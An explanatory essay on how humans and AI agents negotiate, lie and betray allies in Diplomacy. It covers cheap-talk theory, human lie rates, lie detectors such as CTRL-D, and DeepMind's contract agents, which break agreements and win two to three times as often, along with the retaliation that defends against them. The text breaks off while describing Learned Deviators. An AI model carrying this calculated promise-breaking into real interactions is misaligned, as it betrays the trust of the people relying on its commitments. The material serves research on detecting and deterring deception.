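# How AI systems negotiate, keep promises and betray allies in the game of Diplomacy

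## The rules of Diplomacy, and how a lie, a broken promise and a betrayal differ

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer created it in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. Before every turn, the players negotiate with one another in private and then write their moves in secret. The rules don't require them to keep their agreements.

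AI researchers like Diplomacy because players have to persuade one another. Programs first reached top strength in games such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss and there is nobody to persuade. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, point out that most real dealings mix common and competing interests, and that Calhamer designed his game to bring out the tension between the two. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy against people and negotiates with them in writing. Researchers have since set general-purpose language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to play one another. To judge whether such a program plays honestly, one has to know what the rules permit and use words like "lie" more precisely than most players do.

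### The game

Each player runs one country, or power: England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria, Russia or Turkey. The players draw their powers at random, and after that the game involves no chance. The map has 75 provinces, counting the seas. Of these, 34 are supply centres, and each centre allows its owner one unit, either an army or a fleet. Russia starts with four centres and the other powers with three each, which leaves twelve unowned. A power that reaches 18 centres, a majority, wins.

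A year consists of a Spring turn and a Fall turn. In each turn, according to Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the players talk for fifteen minutes (thirty before the opening turn) in whatever groups they like. Each player then secretly writes an order for each of their units, and all players reveal their orders at the same time. Centres change hands only after Fall, when a power takes any centre that one of its units occupies. It keeps the centre after the unit leaves, until another power's unit ends a Fall turn there. That winter, powers that have gained centres may build units, and powers that have lost them must disband some.

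All units are equally strong, and a province holds only one at a time. A lone army cannot push out another lone army, and if two lone armies try to enter the same empty province, both stay where they were, which players call a bounce. An attacker can push out a defender only with support from another unit within reach of the target, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the attack. Units can support a defence in the same way.

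In an example from Anthony and colleagues, France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy and Germany orders its army in Munich there too, so neither gets in. If a second French army, in Marseilles, supports the move, France gets in by two against one. But an Italian army in Piedmont can prevent this by attacking Marseilles, because even a failed attack on a supporting unit normally cancels the support. So Germany needs Italy's help to keep France out of Burgundy.

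A unit can support another player's unit as well as one of its own, and most of the bargaining is about this support. The seven powers are roughly equal in size, so none can make much progress alone. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes cooperation as almost essential to victory, even though only one player can win. A support order for an attack has to name the exact move it supports. If Italy orders support for a French move to Munich and the French army goes elsewhere, Italy has wasted a unit's turn. Allies therefore have to tell each other their planned moves every turn, even though no agreement is binding, including a signed one.

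Players call the messages "press". They may exchange private messages freely in full-press games, but no-press games allow no messages, so players must infer one another's plans from their orders. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) also lists a public-press variant. Alliances still matter in no-press games, since a player can show goodwill by supporting a neighbour unasked. The rules let a power support any unit it can help, even without the owner's consent.

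### A promise about Munich

Suppose France and Italy are allies who have coordinated their orders and not attacked each other for some years. It is a Fall turn. Germany has six centres; France, England, Russia and Turkey have five each; Italy and Austria have four each. France wants Munich, a German centre with one German army in it. France has an army next door in Burgundy, but one army attacking without support cannot dislodge another. Italy has an army in Tyrolia, which also borders Munich, and another in Piedmont, which borders Marseilles, an empty French centre.

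Italy makes two promises. The army in Tyrolia will support the French attack, and the army in Piedmont will stay where it is.

If Italy keeps its word, France attacks with a strength of two, drives the German army out of Munich and ends the year with six centres to Germany's five. But Italy can also order Piedmont to Marseilles and not order the promised support. Then the French attack fails and the Italian army takes Marseilles, which is undefended. Italy goes up to five centres and may build a unit. France goes down to four, has to disband a unit, and loses one of the three centres where it can build, because a power builds only in the centres it started with. If Italy had made the same move in Spring, France would have had the Fall turn to force the Italian army out before the centre changed hands.

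One can put numbers on this. Games between good players often end in a draw, because the others combine to stop anyone from reaching 18, and researchers need a way to score such games. The usual one is sum-of-squares scoring, which both *Human-Level Performance* and the more recent *DipLLM* (2025) use. A player's score is the square of its own centres divided by the sum of the squares of everybody's centres:

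score of player *i* = C*ᵢ*² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²)

Seven equally good players would average one seventh each, about 14.3%. If the game stopped after the Fall turn above, the scores would be these:

| Power | Before the turn | Italy keeps its word | Italy takes Marseilles |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5 centres, 14.9% | 6 centres, 21.4% | 4 centres, 9.5% |
| Italy | 4 centres, 9.5% | 4 centres, 9.5% | 5 centres, 14.9% |
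| Germany | 6 centres, 21.4% | 5 centres, 14.9% | 6 centres, 21.4% |
| England, Russia, Turkey (each) | 5 centres, 14.9% | 5 centres, 14.9% | 5 centres, 14.9% |
| Austria | 4 centres, 9.5% | 4 centres, 9.5% | 4 centres, 9.5% |

The squares sum to 168 in every column because each column contains the same seven numbers (one six, four fives and two fours), distributed differently among the powers. France's 21.4% is 36/168, and Italy's 14.9% is 25/168.

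Italy gains more than five points this turn by breaking its word and nothing by keeping it. It would gain slightly more by keeping one promise and breaking the other. If it supports the attack on Munich and also takes Marseilles, France, Germany and Italy all finish with five centers, the squares of all the players' center counts sum to 166, and Italy gets 15.1%. A player might still refuse the support, because giving it leaves France with five units for revenge instead of four.

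France could have defended Marseilles. In the sample game in Renegade Game Studios' rulebook, Italy tries the same move from Piedmont to Marseilles in the first Fall turn, and it fails because France orders its army in Burgundy back to Marseilles at the same time. Here that army can't both attack Munich and defend Marseilles, and France chooses to attack because it trusts Italy's promise.

### A fixed total, and why allies can still both gain

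The seven scores always add up to 100%, so Diplomacy is a constant-sum game. Researchers often write "zero-sum", which means the same thing for these purposes. Two players can still help each other, because as a pair they can take from the other five. If the game had only two players, they would have nothing to offer each other.

Before the turn, France and Italy together hold 24.4% of the score. If Italy keeps its word, they hold 31.0%, and the extra 6.5 points come out of Germany. France gets all of the increase, so Italy gains nothing yet from keeping its word. But suppose the alliance lasts another year, and Italy, sure of its western border, moves the army in Piedmont east and takes Trieste from Austria. France then has six centres, Italy five, Germany five and Austria three, and the squares of all the powers' centre counts sum to 170. France scores 21.2% and Italy 14.7%, both well above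 where they began, while Germany has dropped to 14.7% and Austria to 5.3%.

By waiting a year, Italy would get 14.7%, nearly the 14.9% it could have had at once by taking Marseilles, and it would keep France friendly. But it would have to trust France for that year, and France will have an army in Munich, next to Tyrolia. On these numbers, I think the decision is close for Italy, and the scoring rule could tip it. Under draw-size scoring, the other common method, all surviving players split a draw equally. If the game stopped that winter with all seven powers alive, Italy would get 14.3% with or without Marseilles.

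Changing the payoffs makes a bigger difference. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) observe in *Welfare Diplomacy* that in the standard game one player can do better only if another does worse, so even a temporary partnership comes at the expense of those outside it. They devised a variant in which players earn points for centres they don't use to keep up units, so everyone can prosper at once. This makes the game general-sum, meaning that the total payoff depends on what the players do. A promise of peace can then benefit every player, whereas in the standard game it benefits at most the two who make it.

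### Lies, broken promises and betrayals

Diplomacy players use "lie", "broken promise" and "betrayal" loosely. This does no harm in conversation over the board, but it makes honesty harder to measure, because the three don't always occur together.

A player lies by sending a message they believe is false or by stating an intention they do not have at the time. A broken promise is a stated commitment that the sender's later orders do not fulfil, whether or not the sender meant to keep it. A betrayal is attacking or deserting an ally in breach of an understanding the ally relied on.

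When Italy takes Marseilles, it breaks two promises and betrays an ally. Whether it also lied depends on what the Italian player intended during the talks, which the orders don't show. Both promises were lies if the player was already planning the move, but neither was if the player meant them and then noticed the empty centre while writing orders.

Suppose next that Italy promises to stay in Piedmont while intending to take Marseilles, but then becomes too afraid to attack and stays. France sees an ally that kept its word. Italy lied about its intentions, but it did not break its promise or betray France. Similarly, if Turkey falsely tells Italy that Austria is plotting against Italy, Turkey has lied without promising anything or attacking anyone.

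A player can break a promise without lying or betraying anyone, for example by writing the wrong order, because under the rules a legal order stands even if the player wrote it by mistake. Suppose Italy means to support the French move to Munich but writes a move to Munich instead. The French and Italian armies block each other, and the German army stays put. Italy told no lie and did not intend to desert France. More often, presumably, a player promises in good faith, finds that it needs the army at home, and warns its partner in time. If Italy does write the support order, but an Austrian attack on Tyrolia cancels the support, Italy has still kept its promise because it ordered what it said it would, although France gets nothing from it.

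A player can betray an ally without lying or breaking a spoken promise. In a no-press game, where players cannot send messages, two powers may leave their common border empty for years and support each other's attacks, until one of them marches in. This is a betrayal because the victim relied on an understanding between them, even though neither had put it into words.

The Renegade Game Studios rulebook includes an example in which the Russian player falsely tells Germany that he will leave Prussia. He holds there instead, and one German unit runs into the back of another. This is a lie and a broken promise, but without an alliance between the two players it is hardly a betrayal.

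Anyone can count broken promises, with some care, by comparing the messages with the orders. Counting lies requires evidence of what the sender intended. That evidence is either the sender's own account or, for a program such as Cicero, the planned orders it used to write the message.

### Why anyone listens

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) adds that the listener cannot verify them, which is also true of what Diplomacy players say about their plans.

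In some games, players shouldn't believe each other's messages. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that messages carry no information in any equilibrium of a zero-sum game. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. With two players, if my opponent gains when I believe a message, I lose, so I do best to ignore it. Diplomacy is different because it has seven players, and two of them may both gain when one believes the other.

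Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, show when an employer can believe a job applicant's claim about her ability. In their opening example, the applicant, Sally, knows her ability but the employer does not. A demanding job would make her miserable if she were less able, and an easy one would bore her if she were able, so she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If Sally instead wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will claim to be able in either case, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

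Both kinds of message occur in the deal over Munich. When France tells Italy "my army in Burgundy is going to Munich", France wants Italy to believe it because it is true, since Italy's support would fail if ordered for any other move. Italy can therefore take the message more or less at face value. When Italy tells France "my army in Piedmont is staying", Italy wants France to believe it whether or not it is true, so the message alone is worthless, however warmly phrased.

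Most messages fall somewhere between. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the speaker's and the listener's interests partly agree, the speaker reports only a rough range, and the report can be more informative the more alike their preferences are. Suppose Austria knows how badly it needs Italian help, on a scale from 0 to 1. Italy considers every value equally likely and wants to send exactly as much as Austria needs, but Austria always wants 0.1 more than that. An exact figure would be useless, because Austria would add 0.1, Italy would learn to subtract it, and Austria would add more. Now suppose Austria can say only "quiet" (below 0.3) or "in danger" (above 0.3), and Italy responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. If Austria's need is 0.2, it would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports that things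 are quiet. It could still exaggerate by saying "in danger", but it would then get far more help than it wants. If Austria always wanted at least 0.25 extra, Italy could learn nothing even from a two-word report.

Talk also helps players stay out of each other's way. In the rulebook's sample game, France and Germany both order a unit to Belgium in the same turn, and neither gets in. Each would prefer to have Belgium, but would probably rather settle who gets it than have both units blocked there every year. Farrell studied a similar problem, in which two firms consider entering a market with room for only one. He found that cheap talk lets the firms coordinate partly, but not completely if their interests conflict even slightly.

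France may still have reason to believe Italy's promise about Piedmont, because the game goes on. France's help next year is worth something to Italy, as the Trieste arithmetic showed, and Italy would lose it by taking Marseilles. If France can see that Italy has more to gain from another year of alliance than from one centre now, the promise becomes believable, though it is Italy's incentive that France is trusting. When players have agreed to stop after, say, Fall 1907, they have no future help to lose by breaking a promise about that last turn. Mukobi and colleagues prove something similar for a simplified version of their variant. Players there can keep an agreement to disarm because the others would seize a cheat's centres, except when too few turns remain for that punishment.

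Within a game, a betrayal can also damage the betrayer's reputation with players other than the victim. All seven players see the Italian army arrive in Marseilles, but Italy made its promise to France in private. France can denounce Italy to the others, and may show them a written agreement if there is one, but the denunciation is also cheap talk, and France has an obvious motive for making it. The theory doesn't determine how much trust a betrayer actually loses, which has to be measured from records of play.

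However well interests align, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to treat all messages as noise, since nobody then has a reason to send anything else. Economists call this babbling. Farrell and Rabin think it is an absurd prediction for people who share a language, because listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) had seven copies of one language model play Welfare Diplomacy. The copies achieved more joint welfare when they exchanged real messages than when they exchanged random ones or none. The experiment had five short games per condition and used the variant where interests overlap most, which is the easy case for cheap talk.

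Farrell and Rabin assume a speaker who tells the truth only out of self-interest, but they remark that real people seem to lie less, and to question one another less, than game theory suggests. They cite a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk did better than the theoretical maximum for players with private information, and take this as a sign that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie.

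## How often people lie and betray in recorded games

Records of Diplomacy games allow a partial test of Farrell and Rabin's remark that people lie less than theory suggests. Websites that host the game store every message and order, which is enough to count broken promises but not lies. The figures also serve as a baseline for AI systems, since judging whether a program is unusually deceitful requires knowing how much people lie in the same game.

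### Betrayals found in the orders

For *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), Niculae, Kumar and colleagues collected 249 games with about 145,000 messages from two websites, where a single turn took nine days on average. They worked out who was friends with whom from the orders alone. Supporting another player's unit counted as friendly, while invading that player's territory or supporting one of their enemies counted as hostile. They ignored bounces, because allies sometimes arrange one to keep a province empty.

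Niculae and colleagues counted a friendship as established if the players had supported each other at least twice in a row, over at least three turns, with no more than five turns between friendly acts. If at least two hostile acts followed, they called it a betrayal, and the player who attacked first was the betrayer.

Italy's seizure of Marseilles in the Munich example might not count as a betrayal under this method. France and Italy had coordinated and kept the peace for years, but the method also requires support orders in both directions and a second attack after the first. A player who openly ends an alliance and attacks the next year would count as a betrayer, even though the ally had warning. The orders show that one player turned on a proven ally, but not what the two had agreed.

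Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2016) report 250 betrayals, or about one per game, in *Diplomacy Betrayal Dataset*, the notes to their published data. The count excludes early alliances that collapsed after a turn or two. Friends became enemies about five times as often as enemies became friends. A friendship two turns old had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for one that had lasted ten turns or more. The researchers don't state the period these chances cover, so neither figure can be read as a rate per turn.

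Older alliances may be safer because allies trust each other more as they cooperate, or because the fragile alliances have already broken up, leaving pairs whose positions on the map suit cooperation. The percentages fit either explanation.

### What changes before a betrayal

In one of the games, Germany proposed that Austria send its armies east with German support. Austria replied, "Sounds like a perfect plan!", thanked Germany, and immediately invaded it. Niculae and colleagues studied whether messages like Austria's differ from those of a player who intends to remain an ally.

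They paired each betrayal with a friendship of similar length, at a similar stage of the game, that never ended in an attack. They used only messages sent before the last friendly act, while the victim was still cooperating. Software rated the sentiment of each sentence and the politeness of each message, and counted words that refer to future plans, such as "next" and "thereafter".

Eventual betrayers wrote more positive sentences than their victims or players in lasting friendships. The victims talked more about future plans. The betrayers were slightly more polite, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.09, so a gap at least this large would appear about 9% of the time if there were no real difference). In friendships that ended in betrayal, the two players sent unequal numbers of messages.

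In friendships that lasted at least four turns, Niculae and colleagues compared the turn before the last friendly act with all earlier turns. As the attack came closer, betrayers became even more positive but less polite, while victims became more polite, made more requests and planned more. The researchers suggest that the earlier politeness may have been part of the deception, or that a partner's rude demands may have made the alliance less valuable and hastened its end.

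These signs are real but weak. A statistical model that used them to tell friendships that would end from ones that would last, turn by turn, was right 57% of the time, against 52% for chance. Predicting the timing was harder, since only 14% of turns came just before the last friendly act. On this task the model had an F1 score of 0.31 out of a maximum of 1, while raising the alarm on every turn would have scored about 0.25. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that the alarms catch). Of the false alarms, 39% were only early, falling within two turns of the last friendly act.

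Niculae and colleagues say that the model did better than the victims, who had failed to foresee the attack. This claim is weak because they selected the victims for having been fooled. A player who saw the attack coming and struck first would appear in these data as the betrayer. The researchers also withheld the board position from the model, and a good player presumably watches an ally's armies at least as closely as the wording of the ally's messages.

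### Lies that the senders marked

For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov, Cheng and colleagues recruited people to play twelve games. Senders marked each message as true or as a lie, and recipients marked whether they believed it. The instructions, quoted in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), described lying as saying something one knows to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener.

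*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reused the data, reports that the players sent 17,289 messages and marked 842 of them as lies. That is 4.9%, or about ten lies per player per game. *PU-Lie* (2025), which describes a later lie detector trained on the same games, reports about 4.5%.

Most of the lies were not obviously about moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the 842 lies by keyword, and only 286 contained a word such as "support", "attack" or "hold". Much smaller groups contained words of friendship or excuses such as "sorry", and more than half fitted no category. The sorting is crude, and the published categories add up to only 824, but it suggests that comparing promises with orders would miss many lies. In an example from *PU-Lie*, Italy assures another player that "every single message I've sent you all game has been truth". The sender marked this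 as a lie, but no order could have exposed it.

Recipients were poor at spotting lies. About 25% of the messages they suspected were lies, and they caught only about 20% of all lies. A neural network that Peskov and colleagues trained on the messages and the relative strength of the two players did about as well, with a precision of 26% and a recall of 17%. The recipients still did better than chance, since random suspicion would have been right about 5% of the time. They also had reason to be trusting, because a player who believed everything would have been right about 95% of the messages, although the few mistakes might have lost that player a supply centre.

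The senders' marks also have gaps. They depend on players being candid with the researchers, and having to label every message may have discouraged some players from lying. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* notes that some top players deceive others without saying anything untrue. These players would have nothing to mark, and neither would a player who broke a promise made in good faith.

### Offers that are too good to be true

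Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to detect lies by combining the words of a message with an estimate of what each player stood to gain. Their method, CTRL-D, uses Cicero's value function, which estimates how well a player will do in the rest of the game, given the position and everyone's orders for the turn.

The procedure starts with a message in which one player asks another for a specific order. Software translates the message into a formal notation and extracts the orders the sender wants from the recipient and the orders the sender promises in return. Cicero's strategy model then supplies the orders the recipient would otherwise have given. The method also needs a move the sender could make to take advantage of the recipient instead of keeping the promise. The value function can then estimate the offer's value.

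In the deal over Munich, for example, Italy promises to support the French attack and to keep its other army out of Marseilles. Suppose France had otherwise planned to bring its army in Burgundy back to defend Marseilles. The scores below are the sum-of-squares scores from the last section, taken at the end of that turn as a stand-in for Cicero's longer-range estimates.

*Bait* is what France gains by accepting the offer if Italy is honest:
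France attacks, Italy keeps its word (21.4%) − France defends, Italy keeps its word (14.9%) = 6.5 points

*Switch* is what France loses, having accepted, if Italy is not honest:
France attacks, Italy keeps its word (21.4%) − France attacks, Italy takes Marseilles (9.5%) = 11.9 points

*Edge* is what Italy gains from having persuaded France:
Italy's score if it moves on Marseilles while France attacks (14.9%) − Italy's score if it moves on Marseilles while France defends (9.5%) = 5.4 points

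When bait, switch and edge are all high, the offer is attractive to the recipient, but a false offer would hurt the recipient and help the sender. In one example, Austria asks its ally Italy to support an Austrian army in Serbia against Turkey, but Austria could attack Italian-held Trieste instead. The researchers put the bait at about 0.054, the switch at 0.102 and the edge at 0.011, so Italy would lose nearly twice as much from a betrayal as it would gain from an honest deal.

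None of this shows that the sender is lying. The Munich figures would be the same if Italy meant every word, because they measure opportunity, not intent. Almost any useful alliance gives each partner a chance to hurt the other. When Wongkamjan and colleagues flagged messages based only on whether all three values passed a threshold, only 14% of the flagged messages were lies.

The final step adds the wording of the message. BERT, a language model that turns text into numbers, encodes the message, and a small neural network combines that encoding with the three values to estimate the probability of a lie. The researchers trained this classifier on 344 messages that experts had annotated, 59 of them lies, and on 1,500 others from the twelve games. They tested it on 1,000 more messages, 80 of them lies. For comparison, they gave the board position, the message and Cicero's predicted orders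 to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, and asked it whether the message was a lie.

| Who or what judged the messages | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients in the games | 25.2% | 20.3% |
| Network of Peskov and colleagues | 26.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama, asked whether the sender is deceptive | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama, comparing predicted orders with the message | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
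| CTRL-D, only on messages that propose moves | 86.8% | 41.3% |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, of which 19 were lies. It missed the other 61 lies, 41 of which contained no concrete proposal to evaluate. The one truthful message it flagged was a German offer not to interfere with a Russian move into Galicia. Germany kept this promise, although it could have gained by breaking it.

When asked directly, Llama 3.1 8B called 45.5% of the messages deceptive. Its precision was 9.5%, close to what random flagging would achieve, since 8% of the test messages were lies. Prompting it to reason step by step didn't help, and it raised more false alarms when the researchers gave it the bait, switch and edge values. The model was small even in 2024, so this comparison is a poor guide to what the strongest models could do now.

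The 95% precision also needs some caution. Two more mistakes among the 20 flagged messages would have lowered it to 85%, and replacing BERT with a similar language model, RoBERTa, gave a precision of 76.7% and a recall of 41.3%. The comparison with the recipients is rough because their scores evidently come from a different set of messages (no whole number of lies out of 80 gives 20.3%). The researchers did not compare the classifier with a version trained on the text alone, so it is unclear how much the value function contributes.

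The researchers then ran CTRL-D on 40,000 games from the website webDiplomacy, which contain 13 million messages and include games with Cicero. Nobody had marked the lies in these games, so human reviewers checked the flagged messages against the sender's final orders. They found that 72.7% of the messages CTRL-D flagged were deceptive, compared with 28.2% of those Llama flagged by comparing orders. However, this check counted broken promises rather than lies. The reviewers also didn't search the unflagged messages, so the share of deceptive messages that each method caught is unknown.

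### Who the players were

The players in these studies were not a random sample of Diplomacy players. Niculae and colleagues studied people who had chosen to play long games online, and Peskov and colleagues recruited volunteers who knew that researchers were recording their lies. Twelve games have only 84 seats, so a few habitual liars could shift the rate noticeably. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), which compares how people and language models negotiate, uses webDiplomacy games from an administrator who kept only experienced, reliable players with more than one win.

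The lie rate also depends on how much people chat, because greetings and jokes count as honest messages and lower it. The recruited players sent about 1,440 messages per game, against about 580 in the games Niculae and colleagues collected. Among the 344 messages with expert-annotated negotiations, 17% were lies, more than three times the overall rate, though the annotators may not have chosen them at random. Ten lies among the 206 messages that an average player sent in the recruited games make a rate of 4.9%. A program that told the same ten lies in 60 messages would have a rate of 17%.

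## Simulated agents that make formal agreements and can break them

With programs, researchers can change one habit and play thousands of games to see what difference it makes. Records of human games can't show what would have happened if, for example, Italy had been more loyal. Programs have negotiated in Diplomacy since the 1980s. *Diplomat, an agent in a multi agent environment* (Kraus and Lehmann, 1988) presents a program that proposed plans to other powers and could explain its goals to potential allies or hide them. It played against people in a formal language, with sentences such as "Russia will help Turkey's attempt to enter Serbia", and its designers could set how aggressive, daring and loyal it was. *Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations*, by Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann, reports that over 100 seasons Diplomat played better than a very experienced player and broke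 agreements as people do. In 92% of 63 cases, it correctly predicted whether its ally meant to keep an agreement. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many agreements the allies kept. If they kept nine in ten, a program that trusted everyone would have been right about as often.

In 2002 a group of programmers began building DAIDE, the Diplomacy AI Development Environment, where programs could play one another and negotiate in three-letter codes. DAIDE's *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* (2010) arranges the codes in levels, from peace and alliances up to explanations. At level 80 a player can demand that another account for moves that conflict with an earlier message, and one of the standard replies is "I'm sorry". For years the strongest DAIDE program was Jason van Hal's Albert. According to the programming notes in *Coding Press* (2013), Albert treats a breach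 of peace as an act of war that cancels all other agreements, and it sometimes falsely accepts a proposal, but only from an enemy. *DipBlue*, by Ferreira, Lopes Cardoso and Reis, describes a program that keeps a trust score for every other player. An attack lowers the attacker's score, most of all if the attacker was a trusted ally. Negotiation helped DipBlue when its allies were loyal, and the trust score limited the damage when they weren't. But *The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy* (2019) reports that none of the negotiating programs entered in competitions in 2017 and 2018 did significantly better than a program that didn't negotiate.

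### Contracts between two powers

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for Diplomacy programs to make agreements. The researchers, most of whom worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, started from the no-press agents of Anthony and colleagues, which already played well without messages. Each agent is a program that plays one power. Its policy network proposes likely orders for a position, and its value network estimates every power's chance of winning from that position. To choose its orders, the agent samples several candidates from the policy network, samples likely orders for the other six powers, and takes the candidate that leads to the best average estimate.

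A contract restricts what two powers may order in the coming turn. Formally, it is a pair D = (R₁, R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the sets of orders each side may still give. A side breaks the contract by giving orders outside its set. In the deal over Munich, the French set would contain every combination of French orders in which the unit in Burgundy attacks Munich, and the Italian set every combination of Italian orders in which the unit in Tyrolia supports that attack and the unit in Piedmont stays where it is. Contracts last one turn, so an alliance in these games is a series of consecutive contracts between the same two powers.

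Kramár and colleagues tried two protocols, or procedures for reaching a contract. The Mutual Proposal protocol has only one contract, called Peace. Under Peace, neither side may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. Peace would have kept Italy out of Marseilles but would not have obliged Italy to support the attack on Munich. Each agent decides whether to offer Peace to each of the other six, and the contract holds if both sides offer it. An agent can be at peace with several powers at once.

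The Propose-Choose protocol allows much more detailed deals, in which a contract fixes the order of every unit on both sides. Each agent can send one contract to each other power, then picks one from all those it has sent or received. Two agents reach an agreement only if they pick the same contract, though an agent may also say that it would accept either its own proposal to a partner or the partner's proposal to it. So an agent has at most one partner per turn, and a greedy offer will usually fail because the recipient has better ones to choose from.

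### How an agent values a contract

The agent decides whether to offer a Peace contract by simulating the coming turn many times with the contract and many times without it. It offers the contract if it estimates a higher chance of winning with it. It can ignore the other side's interests because the other side does the same calculation for itself.

Propose-Choose is harder. A turn of Diplomacy has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders, so no agent can examine every contract. Instead it samples plausible orders for both sides, keeps those that do well on a weighted mix of the two sides' interests, and pairs them up into candidate contracts. It then ranks these by the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory that picks the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains:

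score = (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *u* is a side's chance of winning under the contract and *d* is its chance without it. If either side would lose by the deal, the score is zero. Suppose France has a 15% chance of winning without a deal and Italy has 10%, and that they could sign one of these three contracts (the numbers are invented):

| Contract | France | Italy | Score | Score if Italy could get 12% from a deal with Austria |
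|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21% | 11% | 6 × 1 = 6 | 0 |
| B | 18% | 13% | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| C | 17% | 14% | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

Contract A adds the most to the pair's combined chances, seven points compared with six for each of the others, but nearly all of the gain goes to France. The rule selects B, which Italy is more likely to accept. It also never selects a contract when another would be better for both sides.

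An agent that fails to agree with France can still sign with another power, so its fallback is its best deal elsewhere. The last column shows that if Austria would give Italy 12%, contract A is worthless to Italy and C scores higher than B. Each agent therefore simulates the bargaining among all seven powers. It assumes that each pair would settle on its best-scoring contract, raises every power's fallback accordingly, and repeats this several times before making its offers.

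### What the negotiators gained

Kramár and colleagues mixed negotiating agents with silent ones that used the same networks, and played 10,000 games with each mixture. The negotiators won up to 56% more often than the silent agents with Peace contracts, and up to 2.49 times as often with Propose-Choose. Each negotiator's advantage grew with the number of other negotiators, since it then had more possible partners.

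The ratio somewhat overstates the negotiators' gain. If six of them play one silent agent, every game has a winner and the ratio is 2.49, then each negotiator wins about 15.6% of the games and the silent agent about 6.3%. An even share is 14.3%, so the negotiators gain little, while the silent agent loses more than half of its wins. The gap between the two protocols also reflects the contract on offer as much as the procedure. A Peace contract only rules out actions, and the researchers think another kind of contract might have made Mutual Proposal stronger.

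### Agents that break their contracts

In these first experiments the agents could not break a contract, whereas agreements in Diplomacy are not binding. Kramár and colleagues then let agents break contracts. They called the agents that still kept every contract Baseline Negotiators and tested them against two kinds of deviator, agents that could break their agreements.

A Simple Deviator makes contracts in the usual way and then picks its orders as if it had made none. It won significantly more often than the Baseline Negotiators because the contract restricted only its partner's orders. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract and compares its best orders overall with its best orders within the contract. If the best orders overall look better, it breaks the contract. Playing Italy, for example, it would expect the French army to leave for Munich and notice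 that Marseilles was open. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators. Baseline Negotiators are vulnerable in much the same way as the cooperative language models that Mukobi and colleagues tested in Welfare Diplomacy.

These agents break promises, but it is doubtful whether they lie. During negotiations, a deviator runs exactly the same calculation as an honest agent, assuming that both sides will keep the contract. It considers breaking the contract only later, when it chooses its orders, like the Italian player who meant the promise and then saw the empty centre. The win rates therefore measure the benefit of breaking promises without having planned to. A program that planned its breaches while negotiating might win even more often, for instance by steering its partner's armies away from the centre it wanted.

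### Refusing contact and punishing

Kramár and colleagues built two kinds of agent to resist deviators. Both behave like Baseline Negotiators until a partner breaks a contract with them. From then on, a Binary Negotiator makes no more contracts with that partner for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent goes further and chooses orders that hurt the deviator. Instead of its own chance of winning, *V*ᵢ, it maximizes

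*V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ

where *V*ⱼ is the deviator's chance of winning and α sets how much the punishment matters. The researchers used α = 1, which gives the two equal weight. Suppose one set of orders would leave the Sanctioning Agent with a 16% chance and the deviator with 14%, and another would leave them with 13% and 8%. The difference is two points for the former and five for the latter, so the agent gives up three points of its own chances to cost the deviator six.

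| Opponents of the Conditional Deviators | Response to a broken contract | How often a deviator wins compared with one of its opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiators | None | Two to three times as often |
| Binary Negotiators | No more contracts with the deviator | Less often in some mixtures; still more often when there are few Binary Negotiators, but by a much smaller margin |
| Sanctioning Agents | Orders that also lower the deviator's chances | Much less often, if the Sanctioning Agents outnumber the deviators |

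Refusing contact with a deviator works because contracts are valuable. A deviator can cheat each Binary Negotiator only once, and after cheating all of them it is no better off than a silent agent. Punishment also hurts the deviator directly on the board. Neither defence harms play among honest agents, who go on making contracts with one another as before.

Only the victim responds, however. If Italy breaks a contract with France, Austria goes on dealing with Italy as before. These defences therefore don't depend on reputation, and France doesn't need to persuade anybody that Italy cheated. A deviator that also lost its other partners would presumably do worse.

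### Agents that learned when to break a contract

The Conditional Deviator is a crude opponent for these defences because it breaks a contract as soon as it expects even a slight gain, which triggers retaliation early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a Learned Deviator, which keeps every contract until it recognises a suitable moment, using two numbers, and then behaves as a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game.

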